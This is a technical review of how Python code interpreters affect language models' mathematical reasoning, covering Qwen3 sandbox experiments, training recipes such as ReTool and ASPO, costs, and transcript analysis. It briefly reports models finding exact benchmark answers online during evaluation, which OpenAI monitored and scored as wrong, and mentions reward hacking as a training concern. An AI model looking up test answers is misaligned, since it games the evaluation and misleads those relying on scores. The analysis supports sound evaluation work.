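In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported tests of three Qwen3 models, used as released, with and without a Python sandbox. The problems came from BeyondAIME, a harder competition-style set from ByteDance. Two of the models were reasoning models, which Alibaba calls Thinking models, and the third was an Instruct model, which is meant to answer more directly. All three did worse with the sandbox available.

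| Model | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy, Python offered | Pass@4, text only | Pass@4, Python offered | Calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.3% | 50.3% | 66% | 62% | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.0% | 58.0% | 79% | 68% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 51.3% | 39.5% | 66% | 58% | 1.38 |

Each model's score with Python comes from 400 attempts. If every attempt were independent, the standard error of a difference between two such scores would be about 3.5 points. The smallest model's loss of 4 points could then be chance, but a loss of 8 points is less likely to be. The smallest model also lost 10.5 points on problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, falling from 68.8% to 58.3%. None of these results would be convincing alone, but they all show a loss.

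The 30B Thinking model is the most puzzling case, because it hardly used the sandbox. Its average number of calls per attempt rounds to 0.00, which means at most two calls in 400 attempts, so faulty programs and misread outputs can't account for 32 lost answers. The prompt did change, and now described a tool and how to call it.

The Instruct model lost the most accuracy, 11.8 points, which doesn't support Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that the reasoning of Thinking models is more easily disrupted. A simpler explanation is that any unfamiliar prompt moves a model away from the conditions in which it learned to reason well. Alternatively, a prompt about tools may resemble the model's training material for short practical tasks, and so lead it to think less before answering. Comparing the length of attempts with and without the sandbox would help to test this second explanation, but they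 report lengths only for attempts with it (15,300 tokens on average for the 4B Thinking model and 17,100 for the 30B). Another good control would be a prompt describing an irrelevant tool, such as a weather service, since an equal fall in accuracy would mean that the effect isn't specific to Python.

The other two models may have had different problems. The 4B Thinking model made about 28 calls in 400 attempts and lost 16 answers, so bad calls could in principle explain its whole loss. The Instruct model used Python regularly and may have used it badly, or replaced reasoning it would otherwise have written out with short programs.

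The 30B Thinking model did not use the tool, but it still scored 8 points lower when the tool was available. Whatever the cause, this contradicts an assumption behind the support theorems, that a model can always leave a tool unused and do as well as before.

Cheng and colleagues then trained the two Thinking models further to use Python and retested them with and without it. The 30B model scored 71.0% on BeyondAIME without Python and 82.5% with it, a gain of 11.5 points, whereas before this training access to Python had lowered its score by 8 points.

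These numbers also help estimate how much of the gain in the Qwen3-8B experiment came from training rather than the interpreter. Lin and Xu compared their trained model with Python to the original model without it. The same comparison gives a gain of 16.5 points for the 30B model, of which training alone accounts for 5, and 17 points for the 4B model, of which training accounts for 4.2. If Qwen3-8B's 15-point gain at one attempt divided the same way, about 11 points would be due to the interpreter. This is a rough guess because the training methods and token limits differ, but it suggests that the interpreter accounts for most of the gain.

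### Frontier models in 2026

Developers often publish scores for their strongest current models either with tools or without them, but not both, so these scores can't show how much running code helps. A score with tools is still enough for a customer who will always leave them on. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, compares the model with several rivals. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, it reports 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both with tools, and gives no scores without them. It also reports only one score for Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems (97.6%), and only one on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (96.0%).

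Comparing a model's scores with and without tools may not isolate the effect of code, because "with tools" often includes web search. On Humanity's Last Exam, o4-mini scored 14.3% without tools and 17.7% with Python and browsing, so it is unclear from these scores how much of the 3.4-point gain came from Python.

A model that can browse may find the answer online. OpenAI blocked websites where it had seen this happen, had a reasoning model read every attempt for suspicious behavior, and counted flagged attempts as wrong. Most flagged attempts involved problems whose exact solution was available on several websites unrelated to the test. A code interpreter without internet access can't look up answers, so a score is hard to interpret when the model has both tools.

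Smaller models provide a little evidence on science. After training with Python, the 4B model of Cheng and colleagues beat the original text-only model by 14.5 points on FrontierScience, which includes scientific calculations, and by 4.4 points on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on knowledge. The larger gain on FrontierScience would be expected if code helps mainly with calculation. But both gains again combine the effects of the training and the tool, and training alone raised this model's score on BeyondAIME by 4.2 points, nearly as much as the whole gain on GPQA Diamond.

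### What running code costs

Code can shorten a model's responses as well as improve its answers. Cheng and colleagues found that their trained models wrote shorter responses with Python than without it. Length and accuracy also depended on how the model used Python. They trained one copy of the 4B model on examples with many short programs and another on examples with a few long ones. On BeyondAIME, the first copy averaged 29.3 calls and 37,200 tokens per attempt, while the second averaged 1.2 calls and 68,300 tokens and was less accurate.

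Counting each token only once favors frequent calls, because a developer who pays by the token may have to pay for the whole history again each time the model resumes after a call. With $n$ calls spread evenly over an attempt of $L$ tokens, the model rereads about $nL/2$ tokens. That is roughly 545,000 tokens, or 15 times the length of the attempt, for the copy that makes many calls, and about 41,000 for the other copy.

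OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra. At those rates, counting the whole attempt as output, the attempt with many short programs would cost $1.86 to write and $5.45 to reread, for a total of $7.31. The attempt with few programs would cost $3.42 to write and $0.41 to reread, for a total of $3.83. The attempt with many programs is nearly twice as expensive, even though it is shorter. Providers usually store the history and charge less for rereading it, and OpenAI has separate rates for this. Running many short programs becomes the cheaper approach once rereading costs less than about 31% of the normal input price.

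Running code more often doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. On AIME 2025, the model that Lin and Xu trained averaged 1.3 rounds of code per problem and wrote about 4,000 tokens before the first round. When they changed the training to favor early use of code, the average rose to 3.3 rounds and the first came after about 1,000 tokens, but accuracy stayed the same within the margin of error. On one hard problem, the median number of code calls rose from 2 to 13, and a quarter of the attempts had more than 20.

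The delay is harder to estimate from published figures. A model writes nothing while a program runs, so a one-line call to a slow function can take longer than several pages of reasoning. But most programs for competition problems finish quickly. In the polynomial example, o3 reasoned for 55 seconds with its six calls, while o1 took 79 seconds using only text. OpenAI says o3 and o4-mini typically answer in under a minute, even when they combine tools.

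### How far the comparisons can be trusted

Comparing a model's scores with the interpreter on and off measures the effect of *offering* code, not of running it. If a model uses Python in a tenth of its attempts, the average over all attempts greatly understates Python's effect in that tenth. Looking only at the attempts that use Python doesn't solve this, because the model may call it mainly on problems it finds hard, which would make the tool look harmful. The 30B Thinking model is the extreme case, since offering Python changed its score by 8 points although it practically never used it.

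Scores from different laboratories are even less comparable. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b scored 98.7% on AIME 2025 with tools, while Cheng and colleagues measured 86.7% for the same model on the same problems, also with tools. Differences in the prompt, the sandbox, the token limit or the amount of reasoning requested could each have contributed to this 12-point gap. The gap is larger than o4-mini's gain from Python, so subtracting one group's text-only score from another group's score with tools could badly misstate the benefit of code.

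Contamination, where a model has seen the test problems in training, is a more familiar worry. AIME problems and their solutions are widely available online, and tests on newly released competitions have found strong signs of contamination with AIME 2024. Lemmata's *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* (2025) looked at results on the first 2025 exam within days of its being held. Leading models did about as well on it as on the 2024 problems, which is somewhat reassuring. In a comparison with and without code, contamination would mostly hide the tool's effect, because a model that remembers an answer gets it right either way. But it would exaggerate the effect if only the tool-using model had seen the test problems, as could happen when that model alone has received further training.

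Brute force is the hardest of these problems to remove, because it concerns what a correct answer is worth. Lin and Xu give an example from geometry. A polygon has $m$ sides of length $a$ and $n$ sides of a different length $b$, and its corners lie on a circle of radius $a + b$. For how many pairs $(m, n)$, with both numbers at most 100, can such a polygon exist? Their model turned this into an equation in prose, with $x = a/(a+b)$:

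$$m \arcsin\frac{x}{2} + n \arcsin\frac{1-x}{2} = \pi.$$

It then wrote a program that goes through all 10,000 pairs and checks at a few values of $x$ whether the left side passes from below $\pi$ to above it. The program printed 940, which is correct.

The answer also has a short explanation. A side as long as the radius spans a sixth of the circle. If $b$ is tiny, $a$ is almost the radius, and the $m$ sides span about $m/6$ of the circle. If $a$ is tiny, the $n$ sides span about $n/6$. When one of $m$ and $n$ is below 6 and the other is above 6, the sides span less than the full circle at one extreme and more at the other, so somewhere in between they span it exactly and the polygon closes. A slightly longer argument rules out every other pair, which leaves $2 \times 5 \times 94 = 940$ pairs.

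The model needed real insight to set up the equation, but the program then found the count by search, without the model identifying the role of the number 6. That is fine for someone who only wants the count. But a benchmark that marks only the final number gives a search the same credit as an explanation, so a higher score with Python doesn't show that the model understood more of the mathematics.

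## Experiments in training models to use code

Cheng and colleagues found that letting the released Qwen3 models use Python lowered their accuracy, but raised it after further training. Most published methods for this training have two stages. The model first imitates example trajectories that contain code. It then attempts new problems with a sandbox that runs its code, and is rewarded if an automatic check finds its final answer correct.

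### Imitation, then reward

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied both stages to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open model from Alibaba. To get examples, they collected text-only solutions to mathematics problems and filtered them with help from human experts and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They then automatically rewrote the solutions, replacing manual calculations with code and its output, and discarded any with faulty formatting or a wrong final answer.

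Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to make each token of an example more likely, given the tokens before it. For a problem $x$ and an example trajectory $y$, it minimizes the loss

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for the next token. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that the model has to write itself and 0 for tokens that the interpreter returned. Without the mask, training would also push the model to predict what programs print, which is the interpreter's job. The output stays in the context, so the model still learns how to continue from it. Feng and colleagues say the mask also keeps training stable.

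In the second stage, the model writes its own trajectories, and the harness runs the code as it appears. Feng and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. They gave no reward for running code, even if it ran without errors, to limit reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task.

The next step is to convert rewards into changes to the model. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. Attempt $i$ gets the advantage

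$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that problem. A positive advantage makes every token that the model wrote in the attempt more likely, and a negative one makes every such token less likely.

If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong attempt gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Rewards of 1 and −1 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about 2.65, so a success counts for more when successes are rarer. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward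 equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The advantage is the same for the whole attempt, so if a successful attempt contains one useful call and nine useless ones, all ten become more likely. Training relies on averaging over many attempts to correct for this, since useless calls should appear about as often in failures as in successes.

### ReTool with and without the interpreter

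Feng and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm that usually compares each attempt with a second network's prediction instead of with other attempts. They trained one copy of the 32B model with Python and another on text alone. The untrained model's accuracy on the 2025 problems comes from the 2026 version of their paper.

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
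| Before training | 26.7% | 11.9% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, text only (1,080 steps) | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Imitation only, with Python | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, with Python (400 steps) | 67.0% | 49.3% |

The text-only copy also had an imitation stage, which used text-only solutions. This makes the comparison fairer than the pass@k experiment with Qwen3-8B, in which only the tool-using model had extra training. After training, the tool-using copy scored 27 points higher than the text-only copy on the 2024 problems and 12.6 points higher on the 2025 problems.

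The text-only copy may be a weak baseline, though. Feng and colleagues also list s1-32B, a text-only model that another group built from the same Qwen model, which scored 56.7% on AIME 2024. ReTool's lead over s1-32B is 10.3 points, compared with 27 over the text-only copy. The training data differ, so this isn't a clean comparison either, but it shows that text-only training can take this model well beyond 40%. A training step with Python also includes waiting for programs to finish, so ReTool's 400 steps may have taken more than 37% as long as the text-only copy's 1,080.

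During reinforcement learning, the average response shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, while the programs became nearly five times as long. By the end, about 98% of responses contained code. The model also wrote its first program earlier in the response, although it was not explicitly rewarded for doing so.

Feng and colleagues also highlight an attempt in which a program failed because it called an undefined function. The model remarked on the mistake and rewrote the program with all the definitions in one place. They call this behavior emergent because they hadn't included examples of correcting code. To measure it, they counted words such as "oops" and "wait" between a failed program and the next one. Such corrections peaked early in training and then became less common, which they put down to the model writing fewer faulty programs. However, the model may have picked up the habit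 from long written solutions, which often contain such second thoughts in prose, and then applied it to code.

### From mathematics to 144 tasks

In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the group behind program-of-thoughts prompting) tried the same two stages on a much wider mix of problems. They assembled 144 reasoning and planning tasks, 107 for training and 37 for testing. On one task, which involved rearranging stacks of blocks into a given order, their trained model first wrote a depth-first search, which hit the 60-second limit. It then switched to a more efficient search algorithm, found a sequence of moves, and wrote a third program to check that the moves were legal.

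GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the 6,500 example trajectories for the imitation stage. After both stages, the 14-billion-parameter version averaged 72.4% on the test tasks, up from 44.1% before training. GPT-4o scored 58.6% in text and 70.9% with OpenAI's code interpreter. The trained model had an advantage because the test tasks come from the same three collections as the training tasks. But when Chen and colleagues trained a version on only two of the collections, it did about as well on the third as the version trained on all three.

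Most of the improvement seems to come from imitation. Ordinary reinforcement learning added only 3.4 points on average across models of three sizes, partly because the tasks were so varied. The gain was 27.4 points with training on a single task and shrank to 3.3 as the number of tasks rose to 107.

The advantage formula helps explain this. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, a group of $G$ attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

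$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

The model learns about correctness only from these mixed groups. With the groups of five that Chen and colleagues used, 94% of groups are mixed at $p = 0.5$, 23% at $p = 0.05$ or $p = 0.95$, and only 5% at $p = 0.01$. In a broad collection of tasks, many problems have $p$ near 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion by leaving out the division by the standard deviation and showing that the average squared difference between a reward and its group's mean is $p(1-p)(1-1/G)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$.

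Their remedy was to start with the problems the model could learn the most from. They had the model answer each problem 20 times, five times under each of four sets of instructions: use only text, answer with code, choose freely, or choose freely with guidance from a second copy of the model. They then gave each problem a score of $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers, and called this its improvement potential. They began training on the highest-scoring quarter of the problems and added the other quarters one at a time. This raised the average gain from reinforcement learning to 9.3 points, although the last quarter added little.

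Ordering problems by potential also worked better than ordering them by difficulty. This may be because a problem scores high on potential when code solves it and text doesn't, which makes it well suited to teaching a model *when* to use code.

Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage achieved little, probably because the untrained model succeeded too rarely to produce many mixed groups. Chen and colleagues got better results starting from ordinary Qwen2.5 models than from versions that had learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Feng and colleagues found the opposite on competition mathematics, where such a version scored 72.5% on AIME 2024 and the ordinary model scored 67.0%. Strong written reasoning may give a model an initial advantage in mathematics but a disadvantage on tasks that mostly require good programs.

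Running the code takes up much of the training time. Chen and colleagues moved this step from the graphics processors to separate machines and report that this cut training time for the 14B model from about 4,500 to 1,845 GPU hours. They describe the saving as 39%, but a drop from 4,500 to 1,845 is a saving of 59%.

### Why a bonus for early code backfires

Text-trained models tend to reason at length first and use code only at the end. Lin and Xu wanted their Qwen3-8B model to use it earlier, as a way to explore a problem. They first tried to reward this directly. Each correct attempt that contained code received

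$$R_i = 1 + \delta \cdot \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{p_i - \text{mean}(p)}{\text{std}(p)},\, -c,\, c\right),$$

where $p_i$ is now the position of the attempt's first program and $\delta$ is a small negative number. The clip function limits the bonus or penalty to a fixed range. An attempt that used code earlier than average got slightly more than 1, and a later one got slightly less. The training quickly became unstable, and the reward collapsed.

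Dividing by the standard deviation causes the problem. When every attempt in a group is correct, every reward contains the same 1, and subtracting the mean removes it. Only the differences in the bonuses remain, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges them to the size of an ordinary advantage. Making $\delta$ smaller doesn't help, because the division cancels the change.

Imagine eight correct attempts whose first programs come after 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 8,000 tokens. If none of the bonuses reaches the limit $c$, the advantages are

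$$1.53,\; 1.09,\; 0.65,\; 0.22,\; -0.22,\; -0.65,\; -1.09,\; -1.53.$$

Without the bonus, all eight advantages would have been zero, but with it, training makes four correct solutions less likely. The last of these has a negative advantage more than two and a half times as large as the −0.58 given to each wrong answer in the earlier example. The problem also gets worse as the model improves, because more groups then consist entirely of correct attempts.

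Training can also go wrong when a group has a few failures. If seven of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.875. A correct attempt that loses 0.2 for late code then falls below the average, and training discourages it.

Lin and Xu's repair, advantage shaping policy optimization (ASPO), leaves the reward alone. It first computes the advantage from correctness alone, written here as $A_i^0$. If the attempt is correct and contains code, it then adds an adjustment $s_i$:

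$$A_i = A_i^0 + s_i, \qquad s_i = \max\!\left(-kA_i^0,\; \min\!\left(kA_i^0,\; \delta\,\frac{p_i - \bar{p}}{\bar{L}}\right)\right).$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the average position of the first program and $\bar{L}$ the average length of a response, both over the group's correct attempts with code. The adjustment can't exceed a fraction $k < 1$ of the original advantage, so it can't turn a positive advantage negative. In the group with two correct attempts out of eight, each correct attempt starts with an advantage of 1.73. Suppose their first programs come after 1,000 and 5,000 tokens and the responses average 10,000 tokens. With $\delta = -2$, the advantages become 2.13 and 1.33, so training still reinforces both. When every attempt is correct, $A_i^0$ is zero, so the limits and the adjustment are zero too.

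Training with ASPO stayed stable and produced the shift already seen on AIME 2025, with the model writing its first program about 3,000 tokens sooner and running more than twice as many rounds of code. On one hard problem, the original model used code in 12 of 16 attempts, and the ASPO-trained model used it in all 16. Lin and Xu inspected many attempts by hand and found no trivial early programs written just to earn the bonus. But accuracy didn't improve, so the results don't support their original idea that early exploration would lead to new ways of solving problems.

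Chen and colleagues also added small terms to their reward, such as a penalty of 0.1 for taking more than six turns. By the same arithmetic, this could give correct answers large negative advantages. Their training apparently avoided this problem, perhaps because most attempts used fewer than four programs, so the penalty seldom applied. Lin and Xu's bonus, by contrast, differed between attempts in almost every group.

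### A recipe for models that already reason well

Cheng and colleagues faced a different difficulty, because their Qwen3 models already reasoned well in text and training them to use code could weaken that ability. Their training recipe, which produced TRICE-4B and TRICE-30B, mainly concerns which examples the model imitates and when to stop imitating them.

Cheng and colleagues first compared two teachers, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7, which score nearly the same on competition problems. GPT-OSS-120B's programs average 137 tokens, while MiniMax-M2.7's average 325. Each teacher supplied 16,000 trajectories for the 4B copies in the earlier cost comparison, and the copy that learned from GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate. The researchers think short programs are easier for a small model to write correctly. But MiniMax-M2.7 also used code on only two-thirds of problems, so it provided fewer examples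 of code use, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of program length.

Cheng and colleagues then chose problems for the teacher to solve by running it on each candidate with and without Python and keeping those on which Python helped substantially. Compared with training on randomly chosen problems, training on these problems raised the 4B model's score with Python from 69.6% to 75.0% on the Harvard–MIT tournament (HMMT) and from 52.3% to 53.5% on BeyondAIME. Both gains could be due to chance. HMMT has only 30 problems, and they ran each one eight times, so the standard error of the HMMT difference is about 4 points even if all attempts are independent.

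Training only on trajectories with code damaged the model's text-only reasoning. Its BeyondAIME score without a tool fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and 44% of its attempts ran out of tokens, many of them while the model was generating made-up output for programs it couldn't run. Adding text-only trajectories to the training data raised the score to 49.0% without lowering accuracy with Python by more than half a point. Removing examples longer than 16,000 tokens then raised the HMMT score with Python from 78.3% to 82.5%.

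Even so, after the imitation stage this model scored 53.3% on BeyondAIME with Python, slightly below the untrained model's score without Python. The final 4B model reached 71.3%, so most of the improvement on this test came from reinforcement learning. On HMMT, most of the improvement came earlier, with a gain of 24 points by the end of the imitation stage and about 4 afterwards.

Cheng and colleagues describe three stages of imitation, which they call form, substance and noise. They tracked the 30B model over successive epochs, or passes through the examples. At first the model learned to call the tool often but not usefully, and its accuracy fell. Later the number of calls leveled off, the programs began to contribute to the solution, and both pass@1 and pass@8 rose. Eventually the model began copying accidental features of the teacher's trajectories, such as their length, and accuracy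 stopped improving or declined.

Of three reinforcement learning runs, started from the model after 1, 8 and 16 epochs, only the one from epoch 8 succeeded, and the other two collapsed. The failure from epoch 1 is easy to understand, since the model called the tool constantly but had not learned to benefit from it. The failure from epoch 16 is more surprising, because that model had a higher pass@1 than the one from epoch 8.

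Cheng and colleagues trace its collapse to a mismatch between two programs. Training systems usually run the model in one fast program to write the attempts and in another to compute the updates. Both should assign the same probability to each token, but there are small numerical differences, which matter most for very unlikely tokens. After 16 epochs, the mismatch was about five times as large as after 8. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model had partly overfitted to the teacher, and that interpreter output, which the model didn't write, made it more likely to continue with very improbable tokens.

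Two changes kept training stable. The first was to update the model only once on each batch of attempts. With four updates per batch, the last three used attempts from a slightly older version of the model, and training collapsed. The second change was specific to models like the 30B one, which send each token through only some of their internal subnetworks. Cheng and colleagues recorded which subnetworks the fast program chose and made the training program use the same ones.

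They gave no reward for calling the tool. Instead, they used very hard problems, at about the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They assumed that text-only reasoning would often fail on these problems and that the model would turn to code because it worked. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and setting | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME | IMO-AnswerBench | APEX 2025 |
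|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B before training, text only | 82.5 | 68.8 | 54.3 | 57.0 | 2.8 |
| 4B trained, text only | 79.2 | 71.3 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 5.6 |
| 4B trained, with Python | 96.7 | 86.7 | 71.3 | 68.9 | 13.9 |
| 30B before training, text only | 88.8 | 75.6 | 65.9 | 66.1 | 0.0 |
| 30B trained, text only | 89.2 | 81.7 | 71.0 | 72.3 | 0.0 |
| 30B trained, with Python | 99.2 | 92.5 | 82.5 | 80.3 | 16.7 |

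The second and third rows for each model have identical parameters and differ only in the tool, so comparing them gives one of the cleanest measurements of what Python adds. On the first four tests, Python adds 8 to 17.5 points for the 4B model and 8 to 11.5 for the 30B model. Training mostly improved text-only reasoning too, except that the 4B model's score on AIME 2025 fell by 3.3 points.

The dramatic scores in the last column, which covers a set of extremely hard olympiad problems, are based on very little data. They are all multiples of 1/36, so the 30B model's 16.7% probably represents six correct attempts.

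The trained 30B model roughly matches its teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 99.2% on AIME 2025, 92.5% on HMMT and 77.3% on IMO-AnswerBench. The student equaled the first two scores and beat the third by 3 points. That is impressive for a model a quarter of the size, but the recipe mostly transferred a skill that another model already had. The recipe also raised the scores of GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model that could already use tools, by 3 to 10.5 points on the first four tests.

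### New abilities or better reliability

All of these scores are averages over single attempts, so they rise whether training lets a model solve new problems or makes it more consistent on problems it already solved occasionally. Zhai and colleagues proposed a measure, PASS@(k,T), to separate the two effects. It is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt may use the tool at most $T$ times.

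A larger $k$ gives the model more chances to use a strategy it already has, while a larger $T$ allows strategies in which one request depends on the result of another. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, a model has to find the director's name before it can look up the nationality. If it can search only once per attempt, more attempts won't help unless it already knows one of the two facts.

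In the search experiment, the small gain at 64 attempts could easily be chance, and the other results fit poorly with the claim that training added new abilities. With one attempt per question, the trained model did slightly worse than the base model (33.5% against 36.3%), and it caught up only at about four attempts. Both models also stopped improving after two searches per attempt, so the trained model hadn't learned to use longer chains of searches.

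Zhai and colleagues think the model gave up some reliability to gain new abilities. But this kind of reinforcement learning rewards success on single attempts, so a fall in single-attempt accuracy suggests that the training didn't fully work on new questions. The model trained on only 200 questions and may have overfitted to them.

The contrast with imitation is stronger. A copy of the model trained to imitate expert trajectories for the same 200 questions solved 73 of the 100 test questions. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine that this copy missed and missed one that the copy solved. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time. Imitation also made the model's searches much less varied. Over 64 attempts at a question, the base model produced about 40 different sequences of searches, the model trained with reinforcement learning about 45, and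 the model trained by imitation about 15.

Zhai and colleagues built the expert trajectories from the dataset's annotations, which mark the paragraphs that contain the answer. These trajectories are probably more uniform than ones generated by another model, so the results may reflect the narrowness of the examples more than the effects of imitation in general. Still, the experiment supports Cheng and colleagues' decision to track pass@k during imitation, since reinforcement learning can only reward strategies that the model still tries.

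The matching experiment for code would compare the same model before and after training, with access to Python both times, over hundreds of attempts. Lin and Xu did not do this in their pass@k comparison.

### Removing failed calls without training

A better harness can provide some of the benefit of training. In *PRUNETIR*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) examined calls that end in an error message. Qwen3-8B made an average of 2.0 failed calls on AIME 2024 problems it answered correctly and 14.6 on those it answered wrongly. Harder problems could cause both the failed calls and the wrong answers, so this difference doesn't show that failed calls do any harm. Zhang and colleagues then removed the failed calls and measured the effect.

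When a program runs after one or more failures, their harness deletes the failed programs, the error messages and most of the reasoning about them, and keeps the working program. If two further attempts at a fix also fail, it deletes the whole sequence and has the model continue from the point before the first error. If this happens twice in a row, it prompts the model to reason without the tool for a while.

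| Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 | Accuracy | Calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Python, ordinary harness | 62.1% | 7.7 |
| Deleting failures after a success | 64.5% | 7.4 |
| Also restarting when stuck | 69.6% | 4.9 |
| Also suspending the tool | 72.7% | 4.2 |

Restarting made the largest difference. At least 5% of attempts had been reaching the limit of 50 calls, but with all three rules, 95% of attempts made 10 calls or fewer. Errors of the same type became less frequent after a fix, although deleting errors could have led the model to repeat them. Syntax errors, for example, recurred 0.13 times per attempt instead of 0.60.

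Lin and Xu found that the same model scored 63.3% on the same problems when it reasoned in text, and 78.3% after training with Python. Their settings differ from Zhang and colleagues', so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Qwen3-8B gained nothing from Python with an ordinary harness, and that pruning alone produced about two-thirds as much improvement as training.

The method helps less where errors are not the main obstacle. On BeyondAIME, Qwen3-8B gained 4.4 points, and the ReTool model, which had already learned to write working code, gained only 1.2. The rules also react only to error messages, so a program that runs without an error but computes the wrong thing stays in the context.

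Zhang and colleagues report that the working context shrank by 17%, but this figure excludes the deleted tokens, which the model still had to generate. Deletion also makes a trajectory harder to check. In a persistent sandbox, a failed program may have set variables before it stopped, and a later program can use them after the code that created them has been deleted from the context. To reconstruct how the model reached its answer, a reviewer would need a separate log of everything that ran.

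## What transcripts show about reasoning with code

To find out whether a correct answer came from a proof or from trying a few cases, someone has to read the transcript, including the programs and their output.

### What the code is for

Cheng and colleagues had Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, assign one of four labels to each of TRICE-30B's successful attempts, based on the main purpose of the code. In empirical discovery, the code works out small cases to reveal a pattern. In algorithmic search, it searches a large space of possibilities. In computation offloading, it does calculations that TRICE-30B has already planned. In conjecture verification, it checks a claim that TRICE-30B reached in prose.

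In the labeled attempts, the model used code more often to explore and search than to do plain arithmetic. This suits competition problems, which often have a hidden pattern. But each attempt got only one label for how it used code, even though it could include up to 128 code calls. Failed attempts weren't labeled at all, so the labels can't show which uses of code lead to correct answers.

One of their examples of discovery shows how much can depend on what the model does with the output. Call a positive integer $k$ good if $a^3 = (ka+1)b + k$ for some positive integers $a < b$. The task is to add up all good $k$ up to 1997. The model wrote a program that tried every $a$ up to 2,000, and it found 16 good values: all the numbers from 2 to 12, then 27, 30, 64, 112 and 418. These add up to 728, which is nowhere near the answer. The useful clue is the unbroken run from 2 to 12, which stops there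 only because of the search limit. Setting $a = k^3$ and $b = k^5 - k$ solves the equation for every $k$ from 2 upward, because

$$(k^4+1)(k^5-k) + k = k^9.$$

The program reached $12^3 = 1{,}728$ but not $13^3 = 2{,}197$. Only $k = 1$ fails, so the sum is 1,995,002. Cheng and colleagues report that the model then used algebra to generalize from the output.

One example of search involves 60 numbers in a circle that add up to zero, with neighbors differing by at most 1. The task is to make the sum of every twelfth number as large as possible. The model passed these conditions to a standard optimization routine, which returned a maximum of 15. The routine covers every possible arrangement, so its result is stronger evidence than trying examples, but it doesn't explain why the maximum is 15. In the best arrangement, the five chosen numbers are equal peaks, and the numbers fall by 1 per step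 to a low point halfway between peaks. All 60 numbers average 3 less than the peaks, and their average is zero, so each peak must be 3 and the five peaks add up to 15.

Lin and Xu describe three similar patterns in their own model's transcripts. They use the polygon problem to illustrate turning an insight into a computation, and a triangle problem to illustrate offloading. In the triangle problem, the model worked out exact coordinates in prose and used Python for a long chain of vector calculations.

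Their example of exploration is the problem about cubic equations with the answer $\sqrt{3}$. After its three programs, the model turned to algebra and produced what Lin and Xu call a rigorous proof. It isn't one. The model tried to show that if $a + bi$ is a non-real root of $pz^3 + 2qz^2 + 2rz + s$, with all coefficients positive, then the ratio $\lambda = |b|/|a|$ is always greater than $\sqrt{3}$. It correctly derived

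$$pa^2(3-\lambda^2) + 4qa + 2r = 0,$$

then argued that $3 - \lambda^2$ must be negative because the other terms are positive. But $a$ can be negative, which makes $4qa$ negative too. The polynomial $z^3 + 3z^2 + 4z + 2$, for example, has the root $-1 + i$, with a ratio of 1. The original problem involves two related cubics, and the answer depends on at least one of them having a root with a high enough ratio, but the proof considers only one. The answer is right and the programs ran correctly. The mistake is in the prose, and a program that tried random coefficients would probably have exposed it.

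Some calls serve no purpose. Cheng and colleagues show a model, early in its imitation training, attempting a problem about planes dividing space. A call failed because the model had used the wrong name for the tool, but the model attributed the error to a missing Python library. It alternated between importing the library and repeating the failing call, with the same error each time, for more than 80 calls in a row.

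### One problem, two answers

Qwen3-30B-Thinking answered 75 instead of 88 when counting the different necklaces that can be made from 16 red or blue beads if no three neighboring beads share a color. Two necklaces count as the same if one can be rotated or flipped to match the other.

The usual method, Burnside's lemma, is to count the allowed colorings that each symmetry of the necklace leaves unchanged and then average the counts. A necklace with 16 beads has 32 symmetries (16 rotations and 16 reflections), so the answer is the sum of the 32 counts divided by 32.

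Qwen3-30B-Thinking used this method but got a total of 2,420, which gives the impossible 75.625 that its program later rounded down. The program couldn't reveal the mistake because it reused the same counts. One line set the total for the reflections to 16 times `C[8]`, apparently the count for a circle of eight beads.

TRICE-30B, the same model after further training, used the same lemma but computed the counts. Its first program went through all colorings of circles with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 beads and found 0, 2, 6, 46 and 2,206 allowed ones. The model combined these into a total for the rotations:

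$$2206 + 46 + 2 \cdot 6 + 4 \cdot 2 + 8 \cdot 0 = 2272.$$

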